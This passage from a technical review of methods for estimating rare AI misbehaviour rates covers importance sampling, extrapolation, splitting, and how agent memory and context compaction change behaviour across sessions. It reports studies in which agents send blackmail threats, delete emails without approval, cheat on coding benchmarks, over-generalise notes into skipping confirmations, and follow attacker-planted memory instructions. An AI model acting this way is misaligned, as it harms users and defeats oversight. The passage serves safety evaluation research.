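The lopsided proposal also makes threats in about half of its runs, but nearly all are explicit. In 99% of 100-run tests, no veiled threat appears, and the estimate is about 50 × 0.0004/100 = 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a veiled threat usually appears once and adds 8/100, raising the estimate to about 8%, or 80 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, but the tester makes only one estimate, which will usually be too low and falsely reassuring. The standard error is 0.8 percentage points, larger than the 0.3 points from 100 direct runs.

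Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If μ is the true rate and r is the proposal's rate, then

variance of the estimate = (μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how much the mix of incidents from the proposal differs from the mix the model under test would produce. For the even proposal, r is 0.5 and D is 0, so the bracket equals 1. For the lopsided proposal, r is almost the same but D is about 3,200. A proposal that misbehaves often is therefore not enough; it also has to misbehave in the same ways and in similar proportions. The runs themselves may not reveal a problem, because the incidents that would show it are the ones the proposal rarely produces.

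Judging errors also distort the estimate more than they would distort a direct count. The even proposal writes harmless texts half as often as the model under test does, so these texts have an average weight of about 2. If the judge mistakes one of them for a threat, the estimate rises by about 2/100, or 2 percentage points, which is 20 times the true rate of 0.1%. The tester should therefore check by hand any incident with an unusually large weight.

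### Tests of importance sampling

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* created its proposals by altering a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, importance sampling generally matched direct counts from 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But at that rate, 10,000 direct answers contain about one incident, so the direct count is very uncertain. The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful answers in the direct count. It is therefore much stronger evidence for the method at rates of at least one in 1,000 than at the far lower rates the study also reports.

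Yang and colleagues made proposals by gradually searching over the model's weights. The search follows a substitute signal that is easier to compute than the behavior itself, so it can start without any examples of the behavior. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events defined by whether certain tokens appear, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million, even after counting the computation used in the search. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, estimates for events that rare were usually off by no more than a factor of about 16.

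That is a large gain, but both models are small. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 about 2.6 billion. The researchers also chose events whose probabilities they could verify. For a behavior such as deleting a customer's database, the tester would have to find a suitable signal. If the signal favors only some of the ways to delete a database, the proposal will be skewed toward those ways.

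Another approach repeatedly rewrites one text. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cuts the text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors unusual scores. Combining several series of these rewrites, each favoring unusual scores to a different degree, gives the probability of extreme scores under the original model. Dorman and colleagues used the method to find unusually hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them.

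A tester can also apply importance sampling to the inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using school mathematics problems built from templates with variable parts. A few inputs caused most of the failures, so they learned to sample those more often and needed up to 156 times fewer answers than with uniform sampling. Here the weights depend only on how often the tester chose each input, which the tester knows. Because the method varies the inputs, it suits a family of scenarios with interchangeable details, such as names, deadlines and amounts of money, but not repeated runs of one scenario.

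*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested whether each method could use little compute to build a proposal whose incidents resembled real ones. It collected 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. No method succeeded on the 21 tasks, where rates ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Writing a prompt that asks for the behavior took little compute but produced unrealistic incidents. Training on real incidents worked better but needed about a million model calls. Proposals closer to the real distribution also gave more accurate rates.

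### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

The tester can instead measure the rate in blends of the model under test and a model in which the behavior is common, then extend the trend to the model under test. *Logit-path extrapolation*, published in May 2026, mixes the two models' token scores in varying proportions. The tester measures the rate at several mixtures where it is below 50% but still high enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the model under test. For example, if the rate falls from 20% to 2% to 0.2% over two equal steps in the mixing proportion, the forecast two steps later is 0.002%.

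On Qwen 3 4B, this method took up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling to identify which harmful requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. The model had refused every request tested in all of 100 runs. The method also outperformed importance sampling at this task. The saving applies to ranking requests by risk, and estimating each rate accurately might take more runs.

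*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needs only one mixture. The method compares a model before and after safety training. A setting α is −1 for the trained model and 0 for the earlier one, and higher values exaggerate the difference between them, which makes failures common. The tester uses a preliminary scan, which needs no judging, to choose a value α* where the failure rate is measurable but not close to 100%, then makes about 1,000 runs at α* and counts the failures.

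A count gives one point, and a line also needs a slope. The slope comes from the token probabilities of the failures. For each failing text, the software calculates how quickly the logarithm of that exact text's probability rises as α rises. The average over all the failures estimates the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate at α*. If P* is the failure rate there, the estimate at any other setting β is

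P(β) = P* × exp((β − α*) × s)

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.7, the estimate for the trained model (β = −1) would be 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.7), or about one in 100,000. A slope 10% higher or lower would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.5. The estimate also assumes a straight line, and a curve could change it by more.

Direct counts were available for 41 cases in which Qwen3-8B or a version of it wrote insecure code. The slope method's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of them. The same runs also provide an importance-sampling estimate. In one task, none of the failing programs that the trained model wrote in the direct count appeared among the exaggerated model's failures. Importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate, as with the lopsided proposal above, while the slope method gave 131%.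 For an earlier checkpoint on the same task, 90% of the real failures had matches among the exaggerated model's failures, and importance sampling was closer, at 132% of the true rate compared with about 500% for the slope method.

A tester normally can't know which of these situations applies, because finding out requires observing the rare failures. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report the importance-sampling estimate alongside the slope estimate as a check. A large disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since both estimates come from the same failures.

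### Splitting a rare event into stages

Suppose a tester wants to know how often random prompts lead a model to write at least 20,000 tokens. Any answer that long has also passed 1,000 and 4,000 tokens on the way, so

P(20,000) = P(1,000) × P(4,000 given 1,000) × P(20,000 given 4,000)

where each P is the probability of reaching at least that length. If each factor is 10%, the rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The tester never has to count an event rarer than one in ten.

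The tester starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers, all at least 1,000 tokens. The tester then makes small random changes to these prompts to produce 900 more. If the answer to a changed prompt is shorter than 1,000 tokens, the tester counts the previous prompt again instead. This gives 1,000 prompts that represent the top 10%. The tester keeps the 100 with the longest answers, now at least 4,000 tokens, and repeats the process. In the third group, 100 answers reach 20,000 tokens.

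The three stages use 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 runs. If the prompts in each group were independent, the relative standard error would be the square root of 3 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or about 16%. A direct test with 2,800 runs would produce only about three incidents on average, for a relative standard error of 60%. Reaching 16% would take about 37,000 direct runs. The true advantage over direct testing is smaller because prompts descended from the same ancestor resemble one another.

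In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this procedure on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude at its high reasoning setting, the cutoffs for the successive top tenths were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final group, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In the four cases they checked, the average of five repeated estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim accuracy for rates lower than those they checked.

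The prompts were strings of 40 tokens generated with the help of a small language model, so the results do not predict how often real users would get runaway answers. Using a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. The procedure also works best when a prompt always gets the same answer, but the commercial models answered with their usual randomness, so a prompt could reach a cutoff on one attempt and miss it on the next.

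Splitting can also work within a single run from a fixed start, which is closer to this kind of test. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many partial answers at once and pause them at regular intervals. At each pause, they copy those that look promising, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total weight stays the same.

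For example, 100 partial answers begin with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The tester expands those two to 50 copies and reduces the other 98 to 50. The two answers' combined weight of 0.02 is divided among their 50 copies, giving each 0.0004, while the other 50 answers get 0.98/50 = 0.0196 each. If ten of the promising copies end in misbehavior and none of the others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.4%. Every token comes from the model under test, so no separate proposal is necessary. The estimate is correct on average even if the signal used to pick promising answers doesn't predict misbehavior, but the method is then no more efficient than ordinary sampling.

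One test involved estimating how often a small story-writing model continued a prompt with a toxic story. A million direct samples gave a rate of about one in 80,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate and a random signal, 91% of estimates were zero. With a signal from the model's internal activations, later replaced by a toxicity score, the average of 40 estimates was within 5% of the direct count. The direct count rests on only about 13 toxic stories, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. The spread of individual estimates was also larger than the rate itself, and the gain over direct sampling was only about twofold.

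Testers can also reuse the samples if they change the definition of misbehavior. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, making the event about seven times as common, the best reused samples gave a rate within about 2% of the direct count. Two methods based on proposals gave rates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the original, narrower event.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's activations. Its estimate is correct on average only if a fitted distribution matches the activations that real inputs produce, which is another assumption to test.

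### Access and range of use

The required access rules out many of these methods for testers outside the developer.

| Method | Access to the tested model | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from the worst prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Harmful instructions; multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions |
| Importance sampling with altered activations (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*) | Weights | Single answers: harmful, flattering or invented content |
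| Importance sampling with altered weights (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | Simple text events in two small models |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Outputs | Templates for mathematics problems |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Token probabilities of two related models | Harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B |
| Extrapolation from one mixture (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities before and after safety training | Short insecure programs from Qwen3-8B |
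| Splitting over prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Outputs | Very long or repetitive answers |
| Splitting within an answer (Liu and colleagues) | Activations, and the ability to continue partial answers | Toxic stories; harmful requests |

A tester with ordinary access to a commercial model can therefore estimate how the rate varies over prompts or templates, but has few ways to estimate it for one fixed scenario. A developer can use any of the methods. None of these studies checks its estimates against direct counts on long agent runs, in which a model takes many actions with tools.

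### Why long agent runs are harder

In importance sampling, the weight of a text is the product of the ratios between two models' probabilities for each token, so small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the models typically differ by about 5% on each token. After L tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 0.0025 × L, and n weighted runs provide about as much information as n × exp(−0.0025 × L) equally weighted ones. For 1,000 runs, that is about 880 for 50-token texts and 82 for 1,000-token texts. At 10,000 tokens, a normal length for an agent's run, the equivalent number is far less than one.

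Xun and colleagues found signs of this problem well below that length. They tested two behaviors in answers of up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 50 in their main test. Every method did worse, partly because mismatch added up over tokens, even though the behaviors were not especially rare, at about two and nine in 10,000. The behaviors were also harder to elicit.

Using the proposal for only the first part of a run limits the problem, since every later ratio is 1. But this helps only if the early steps determine whether the model misbehaves. In the blackmail scenario, a few early words about the affair might be enough to lead to blackmail. If an agent sabotages a project on its 200th action, changing its first 50 tokens may barely make the sabotage more likely.

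If the tools and simulated people respond in the same way to both models, the probabilities of their responses cancel out of the ratio and do not add to the weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a formula for conversations with a simulated user that depends on this, but leaves testing it for future work.

Longer runs also give an agent more ways to misbehave. It can sabotage a project by deleting a file, changing a number, or giving a colleague bad advice. A proposal that favors file deletion will underestimate the total rate. Extrapolation has a similar weakness, because if the exaggerated model's failures are nearly all deletions, the slope describes how deletions become rarer and may not apply to bad advice.

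Splitting avoids the weight problem but needs a measure of progress. Length is a natural measure when the event is a long answer, but most misbehavior has no equivalent. Xun and colleagues point out that an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, also lack a natural score, and proposes learning one from data.

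A tester could divide the blackmail scenario into stages by hand, such as writing that the affair could be useful, drafting a message to Kyle Johnson and sending a threat. Multiplying the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before gives the correct rate only if every run that ends in a threat passes through all the stages. If the model sometimes sends a threat without first writing about the affair, the estimate leaves those runs out. Stages that the model cannot skip, such as opening the email that reveals the affair, avoid this error, but the model may reach them so often that using them saves few runs.

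Splitting also requires the tester to copy a run partway through. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to simulated communication networks, stores all the state needed to restart the simulation whenever a run reaches a new level. For an agent, that means copying every layer of state that a reset would restore. This is easy in the text version of the blackmail test, but on a computer with live services, two copies could log in to the same account and affect each other.

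Before relying on any of these methods for agents, a tester should try it on a behavior common enough to count, in the same scenario and with runs of the same length. If the behavior occurs in 1% of runs, 3,000 direct runs give about 30 incidents, enough to show whether the method's estimate is off by a factor of two or more. Agreement at 1% does not guarantee accuracy at one in a million, because the extrapolation is longer and the rarest incidents may take other forms. The tester should therefore also report the direct result. An estimate of one in a million depends on at least one of a proposal, a straight-line extrapolation or a measure of progress, whereas the upper limit of 0.1% from 3,000 runs of the same scenario without an incident depends on none of them.

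## When behavior depends on earlier sessions

Every method so far estimates the behavior rate from one starting state, but many deployed agents never return to that state. An assistant that works for one person for months carries over notes, files and permissions, so each session starts from whatever the earlier ones left behind. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual safety argument, which is that an agent is well behaved in a given episode if that episode's prompt is clean and its actions are authorized. The survey concludes that this argument fails once stored state can authorize later actions. For example, a saved login can still give access long after the user meant it to lapse.

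### What fresh starts leave out

*Path dependence* means that present behavior depends on the course of earlier events. Let h be the state at the start of a session and p(h) the behavior rate from that state. Runs from a reset estimate p(h₀), where h₀ is the reset state. In deployment, session t starts from a state Hₜ that depends on what happened before, so over N sessions

expected incidents = E[p(H₁)] + E[p(H₂)] + … + E[p(H_N)]

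where E is the average over all the histories the deployment could have had. If the average rate changes as history builds up, this sum will generally differ from N × p(h₀).

The chance of at least one incident needs a similar correction. The familiar formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, assumes that every session has the same rate p whatever happened earlier. The general version is

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)…(1 − u_N)

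where uₜ is the rate in session t among deployments that have had no incident so far.

Suppose a fresh agent misbehaves in 0.1% of sessions. After each session there is a 1% chance that a bad note enters its memory, and from then on it misbehaves in 20% of sessions. The chance that the note is still absent at the start of session t is 0.99^(t−1), so the average rate in that session is

0.001 × 0.99^(t−1) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.99^(t−1))

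Adding this up over 100 sessions gives about 7.4 incidents, whereas fresh starts predict 0.1.

| Sessions | Expected incidents, predicted from fresh starts | Expected incidents, actual | Chance of at least one, predicted | Chance of at least one, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.5% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 180 | 63% | over 99.9% |

More fresh runs would not fix the prediction, because 0.1% is the correct rate for a fresh agent. Using the average rate over 100 sessions, 7.4%, doesn't work either. The formula then gives 1 − (1 − 0.074)^100 = 99.95%, far above the true 65%. The result is too high because incidents cluster in the deployments that have the note, while 37% of deployments reach session 100 without it, and most of those have no incidents.

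Clean records are misleading for the same reason. Among deployments with no incident so far, the incident rate levels off at about 1.1%, but the rate across all deployments is 12.6% by session 100.

However, 1% of the fresh runs end with the bad note in memory. A tester who saves the memory after each of 299 fresh runs therefore has a 95% chance of capturing at least one such note, but still has to recognize it as a warning.

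### Changing agents or different agents

A rate that changes over time doesn't prove that individual agents change. Suppose 80% of deployments never misbehave and the other 20% misbehave in a random 10% of sessions, with no memory of earlier ones. The rate of first incidents is 2% in session 1 but only about 0.3% in session 20, because most of the bad deployments have already had an incident by then.

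Research on how AI agents fail during long tasks has faced this problem. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a constant failure rate per minute of human working time as a simple baseline. Later analyses suggested that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Running each task repeatedly helps only with further assumptions.

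*Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. But if the average error rate is fixed, positive correlation usually makes a task less likely to contain at least one error, as it did in the memory example. An error rate that rises during the task would explain the finding better.

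To show path dependence, an experiment therefore has to compare the same agent on the same task with and without a history.

### Six routes from history to behavior

History can reach an agent in several ways, and a reset removes only some of them.

| Route | Example | Does a reset remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long context within a run | The agent loses track of an early instruction | No, because it builds up again during each run |
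| Stored memory | A note says never to ask for confirmation | Yes |
| Changed files and surroundings | An earlier session weakened a security test | Yes for restored copies, no for live services |
| Users who adapt | A user tires of questions and tells the agent to stop asking | Yes if a simulated user starts again each time, but real users keep their habits |
| Other agents | The agent takes over another agent's unfinished work | Yes if the other agents and their messages are reset too |
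| Further training | The developer trains the model on records of its own work | No, because weights are not part of the state |

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory, because a system can have any one without the others. A long scenario run from a fresh start can therefore test the effect of a long context but not the effect of memory. Accidental leaks between test runs use some of the same routes as memory, but a product with memory is meant to carry information between sessions.

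An agent can change its environment in ways that remain after the agent itself is reset. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a link from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The account would have kept its new name even if the agent's memory had been restored.

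Further training produces a new system, so earlier results no longer apply directly. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists lower refusal rates after self-training among the known risks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance in each round of training would compound to a loss of about 40% after 50 rounds. Although this figure is not a measurement, it shows why a tester should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

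### Long contexts and inherited goals

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long history. In a simulated investment fund, the instructions told each agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favor the environment. The researchers ran each model ten times and scored its drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that fit the goal) to 1 (all of it in stocks that did not). Over 30 steps from a fresh start, the newer models, all from 2025, stayed at about 0, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

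The newer models then took over partway through a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. A test with only fresh starts would not have revealed this difference.

All these continuations began from one GPT-4o-mini simulation, chosen because it had drifted, so they show how models respond to that history rather than to histories in general. The effect was weaker in a second setting, an emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first. There, with five runs per model, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over.

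Drift in these experiments also isn't necessarily dangerous. In the emergency room scenario, it meant treating the sickest patients first. In a version of the fund scenario where the goal changed partway through, many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell their old holdings, which looks more like poor execution than a change in the models' goals.

Length alone can make a model less competent. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao gave the same problem in a short and a long version. The models were less accurate on the shared steps in the long version every time, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

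When a context gets too long, the software often replaces older parts with a summary, a process developers call *compaction*. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an email agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterward. The summary kept the user's instruction in 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

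*The Missing Boundary* (2026) distinguishes the effect of summarizing the context from the effect of losing the user's limits. Five models never crossed those limits when they had the full context or a summary that included them. The failure rate rose only when the summary left them out. Runs from a reset state can reveal this problem if they are long enough for the context to be compacted. The email agent's context was compacted only after 100,000 tokens, so a short test would have found a failure rate of zero.

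### Notes that change later sessions

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental match to the worked example. In each session, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user told it to stop asking, and the agent usually wrote itself a note. Combining 20 chores with six wordings of the complaint gave 120 sessions per model. The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, where a safe agent would first ask the user or run a check.

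Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. When they were given notes they had written about what the user had said, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. When they were given the original conversation instead, the rates were between 10% and 60%. Much of the harm therefore came from how the agents wrote down what the user had said. In one note, Sonnet wrote that the user did not want to confirm any actions, including deletions.

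Dangerous notes are hard to recognize. Of 599 notes, 93% were rated as broader than the user's instruction, but the breadth ratings did not consistently predict unsafe behavior. A tester who saves the memory from fresh runs therefore needs to test how the agent behaves with it, not just read it.

Liang and colleagues measured the equivalent of the 20% in the worked example, but not the 1%. They scripted the user's complaint, so the study does not show how often real users cause such notes. They also designed the tasks to bring out harm and tested mostly Claude models.

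The effect depends on the model and on the type of note. In another experiment, agents took notes while making legitimate repairs to outdated software tests. These notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Other notes affected Fable 5 more. After users complained that earlier feedback had been too gentle, its notes led it to claim flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

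Risk can also build up gradually, rather than suddenly from a single bad note. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) let office assistants accumulate memories from thousands of ordinary interactions. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave the agent the same 40 test requests, without saving the answers. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the agent broke a rule with memory but not without it, and if the unsafe content could have come from memory.

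In two synthetic workplaces, this rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a system that favored recent material. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the upward trend, so their content mattered more than their order. Some of the test requests had already caused violations in a pilot, so these percentages do not estimate how often violations would occur in ordinary use. The measure also counts only cases where memory made things worse.

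The same researchers tested agents with access to a computer's files and passwords. As unrelated memories grew from nothing to 20,000 tokens, password leaks became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform. But there were only 20 test tasks, so GPT-5.4's rates of 10% on one platform and 30% on another correspond to two and six tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

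*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a jump much like the one in the worked example. After a coding agent accumulated memories of its own work, the success rate of attacks against it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The study also suggests that particular incidents can trigger such changes, whereas it found a gradual decline with further training.

### Instructions planted by an attacker

An attacker can also plant the note. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) put malicious instructions into messages and documents that an agent read during one session. For example, an imported note told the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense reports. If the agent stored the instruction, the researchers removed the original note and gave the agent a normal task in a new session.

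The study ran 288 cases three times on each of four combinations of agent software and model, for 3,456 episodes. Once an agent had stored an instruction from outside content, it followed that instruction in 59% to 76% of later sessions. In most of the sessions where it followed the instruction, it also finished the task with no visible sign of trouble. These rates do not give the overall chance that an attack succeeds, because they cover only cases where the agent had already stored the instruction, and the first session explicitly asked it to adopt a work convention.

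The worked example assumes that a bad note lasts forever. In a separate experiment with Claude Code running GPT-5, the share of stored instructions that the agent followed fell from 70% to 60% after four unrelated sessions. Across all cases in that experiment, the agent switched from following the instruction to ignoring it in nine and switched the other way in three. Chance could produce that imbalance, so the instructions may not have lost any influence.

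Most of this research is very recent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. That same month, *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that feeds agents misleading memories over several rounds, and reported that the agents became substantially less safe.

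### Forgetting and misbehaving

Some studies of long-lived agents measure competence instead of dangerous behavior. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 simulated sessions. They asked the agents questions about earlier sessions and scored the answers by fixed rules. They found four kinds of decline, and the worst results differed from system to system:

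- **Compression:** with GPT-4o-mini, a memory that summarized itself had lost 88% of the facts by session 50.
- **Interference:** a system that kept every conversation lost no facts, but accuracy fell by 37 percentage points because similar entries crowded out the right one.
- **Revision:** one system gave an outdated answer for 87% of the facts that had changed.
- **Maintenance:** replacing the model that managed the memory cost one system a further 64% of its stored facts.

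A stronger model helped only with the steps it carried out itself. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna cut the loss of facts from 76% to 9% when the model wrote its own memory, but barely helped with interference when the model only read what a search returned.

None of these figures measures how often an agent behaves dangerously. Forgetting could raise that rate, if the agent forgets an instruction not to delete files, or lower it, if the agent forgets its own plan to sabotage a project. A single measure can also mix competence and danger. For example, Al-Tawaha and colleagues' office tests count both an outdated postal code and a leak of private medical details as violations. Their password test measures danger more cleanly.

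Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which the software had compacted the context. A model found 269 constraints that users had set before compaction, and about 81% of them survived in the next summary. Losses were far greater in simulated tests. In the email experiment, the user's instruction survived in 25% of sessions, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test suite in which summaries kept 17% of constraints on average.

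The simulations may therefore exaggerate the overall loss, although the tasks and scoring differed. But in the real sessions, the summaries dropped rules about how to work or what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The study did not measure how often the lost rules led to harm.

### When fresh starts are the right test

If a system starts every session from the same state, as a translation service with no memory and no lasting files does, then every Hₜ equals h₀ and fresh starts give the correct rate for that scenario. Testing such a service with months of invented history would measure a risk it does not have.

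Before relying on this argument, a tester should check what the product loads when a session starts. In long coding jobs, Anthropic uses "context resets", in which a new agent starts with an empty context but receives a file describing the work so far. A mistake or bad instruction in that file can pass to the next agent, so these sessions are not fresh starts in the sense used here.

The outside world can also change while the agent stays the same. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 real messages from an Enron employee's mailbox, covering the 20 months to August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Violations mounted whether or not the agent had memory. Email volume was surging, so we can't tell from the totals whether each message became riskier, but a scenario based on the early messages would have missed the more sensitive topics that came later. For an agent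 without memory, the remedy is to update the scenario rather than add a history of earlier sessions.

### Clearing memory in deployment

A developer can also make fresh starts more representative by clearing the agent's memory during use. In the worked example, this would greatly reduce the number of incidents over 100 sessions.

| When the developer clears memory | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
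|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.4 | 65% |
| Every 25 sessions | 2.3 | 59% |
| Every 10 sessions | 0.97 | 48% |
| After every session | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Clearing the notes every ten sessions reduces the expected number of incidents by 87%, but it lowers the chance of at least one incident only from 65% to 48%. A bad note has less time to do harm, but it can still cause an incident before the next clearing. If a single incident would be a disaster, occasional clearing is therefore much less useful than the 87% reduction makes it look.

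The experiments support clearing an agent's memory when the problem is there. Liang and colleagues' agents were almost always safe without their notes, and in one set of tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, no model behaved unsafely without memory. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets on long tasks because it did not perform well enough with compaction alone.

Other failures would persist after a reset. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judged that restoring the agents' state to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Most of these runs failed to complete a task, so the proportion could be quite different for dangerous behavior.

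Clearing can also cause harm by erasing information the agent needs. For example, an agent that lost its record of payments might pay the same bill twice. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) had models play Battleship, a game of guessing where ships are hidden on a grid. When the strongest models had a record of their earlier shots, at most 0.5% of their shots repeated a square. Without the record, 77% to 91% did, and the models never expressed uncertainty.

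A developer can reduce this danger by reloading the user's rules and a record of completed actions after each clearing. Another option is to repair the memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which facts changed over time. A memory that only added entries eventually did worse than no memory, while one that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. In the worked example, a filter with a 20% chance of removing the bad note after each session would cut the expected incidents from 7.4 to about 1.0, roughly the same as clearing the whole memory every ten sessions. A 5% chance would cut them to 2.9.

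## Starting runs from recorded or constructed histories

To test how an agent behaves after months of work, a tester can save the agent's state partway through that work and reset to it before each run. The tested model then continues from there. Researchers call the history before the tested model takes over a *prefix*.

### From histories to a rate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the histories. They can be records of real use or invented ones, such as two months of office email written by a model.
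2. Cut each history at the point where the tested model will take over, and remove everything after it.
3. Restore the files, memory, accounts and date to what they were at that moment.
4. Let the tested model continue, for one response or for a whole session, and judge only what it does after the cut.
5. Weight the results by how common each kind of history is in deployment.

Restoring the conversation without the files, which can happen when a tester resumes an interrupted run, can put the agent in a situation that no deployed agent would face.

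To apply the weights, the tester sorts the histories into groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the misbehavior rates from each group, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of deployed sessions that begin with a history from that group, then

deployment rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … 

Suppose 5% of an agent's sessions begin with a note in memory telling it never to ask for confirmation. The agent misbehaves in 20% of sessions with the note and 0.1% of sessions without it. A tester who makes 200 runs of each kind will see misbehavior in about 10% of them, but weighting the two rates by how common each kind of session is gives a deployment rate of 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, half that of 400 runs from randomly chosen histories, because 200 of the tester's runs include the note, compared with about 20 under random selection.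 The estimate also depends on the 5% figure being accurate, and that figure has to come from records of real use.

If the tester draws histories at random from real use, common ones appear more often, so the tester doesn't need to weight them. As with scenarios, starting one run from each of many histories usually gives a more precise average than starting many runs from a few.

### Deployment Simulation

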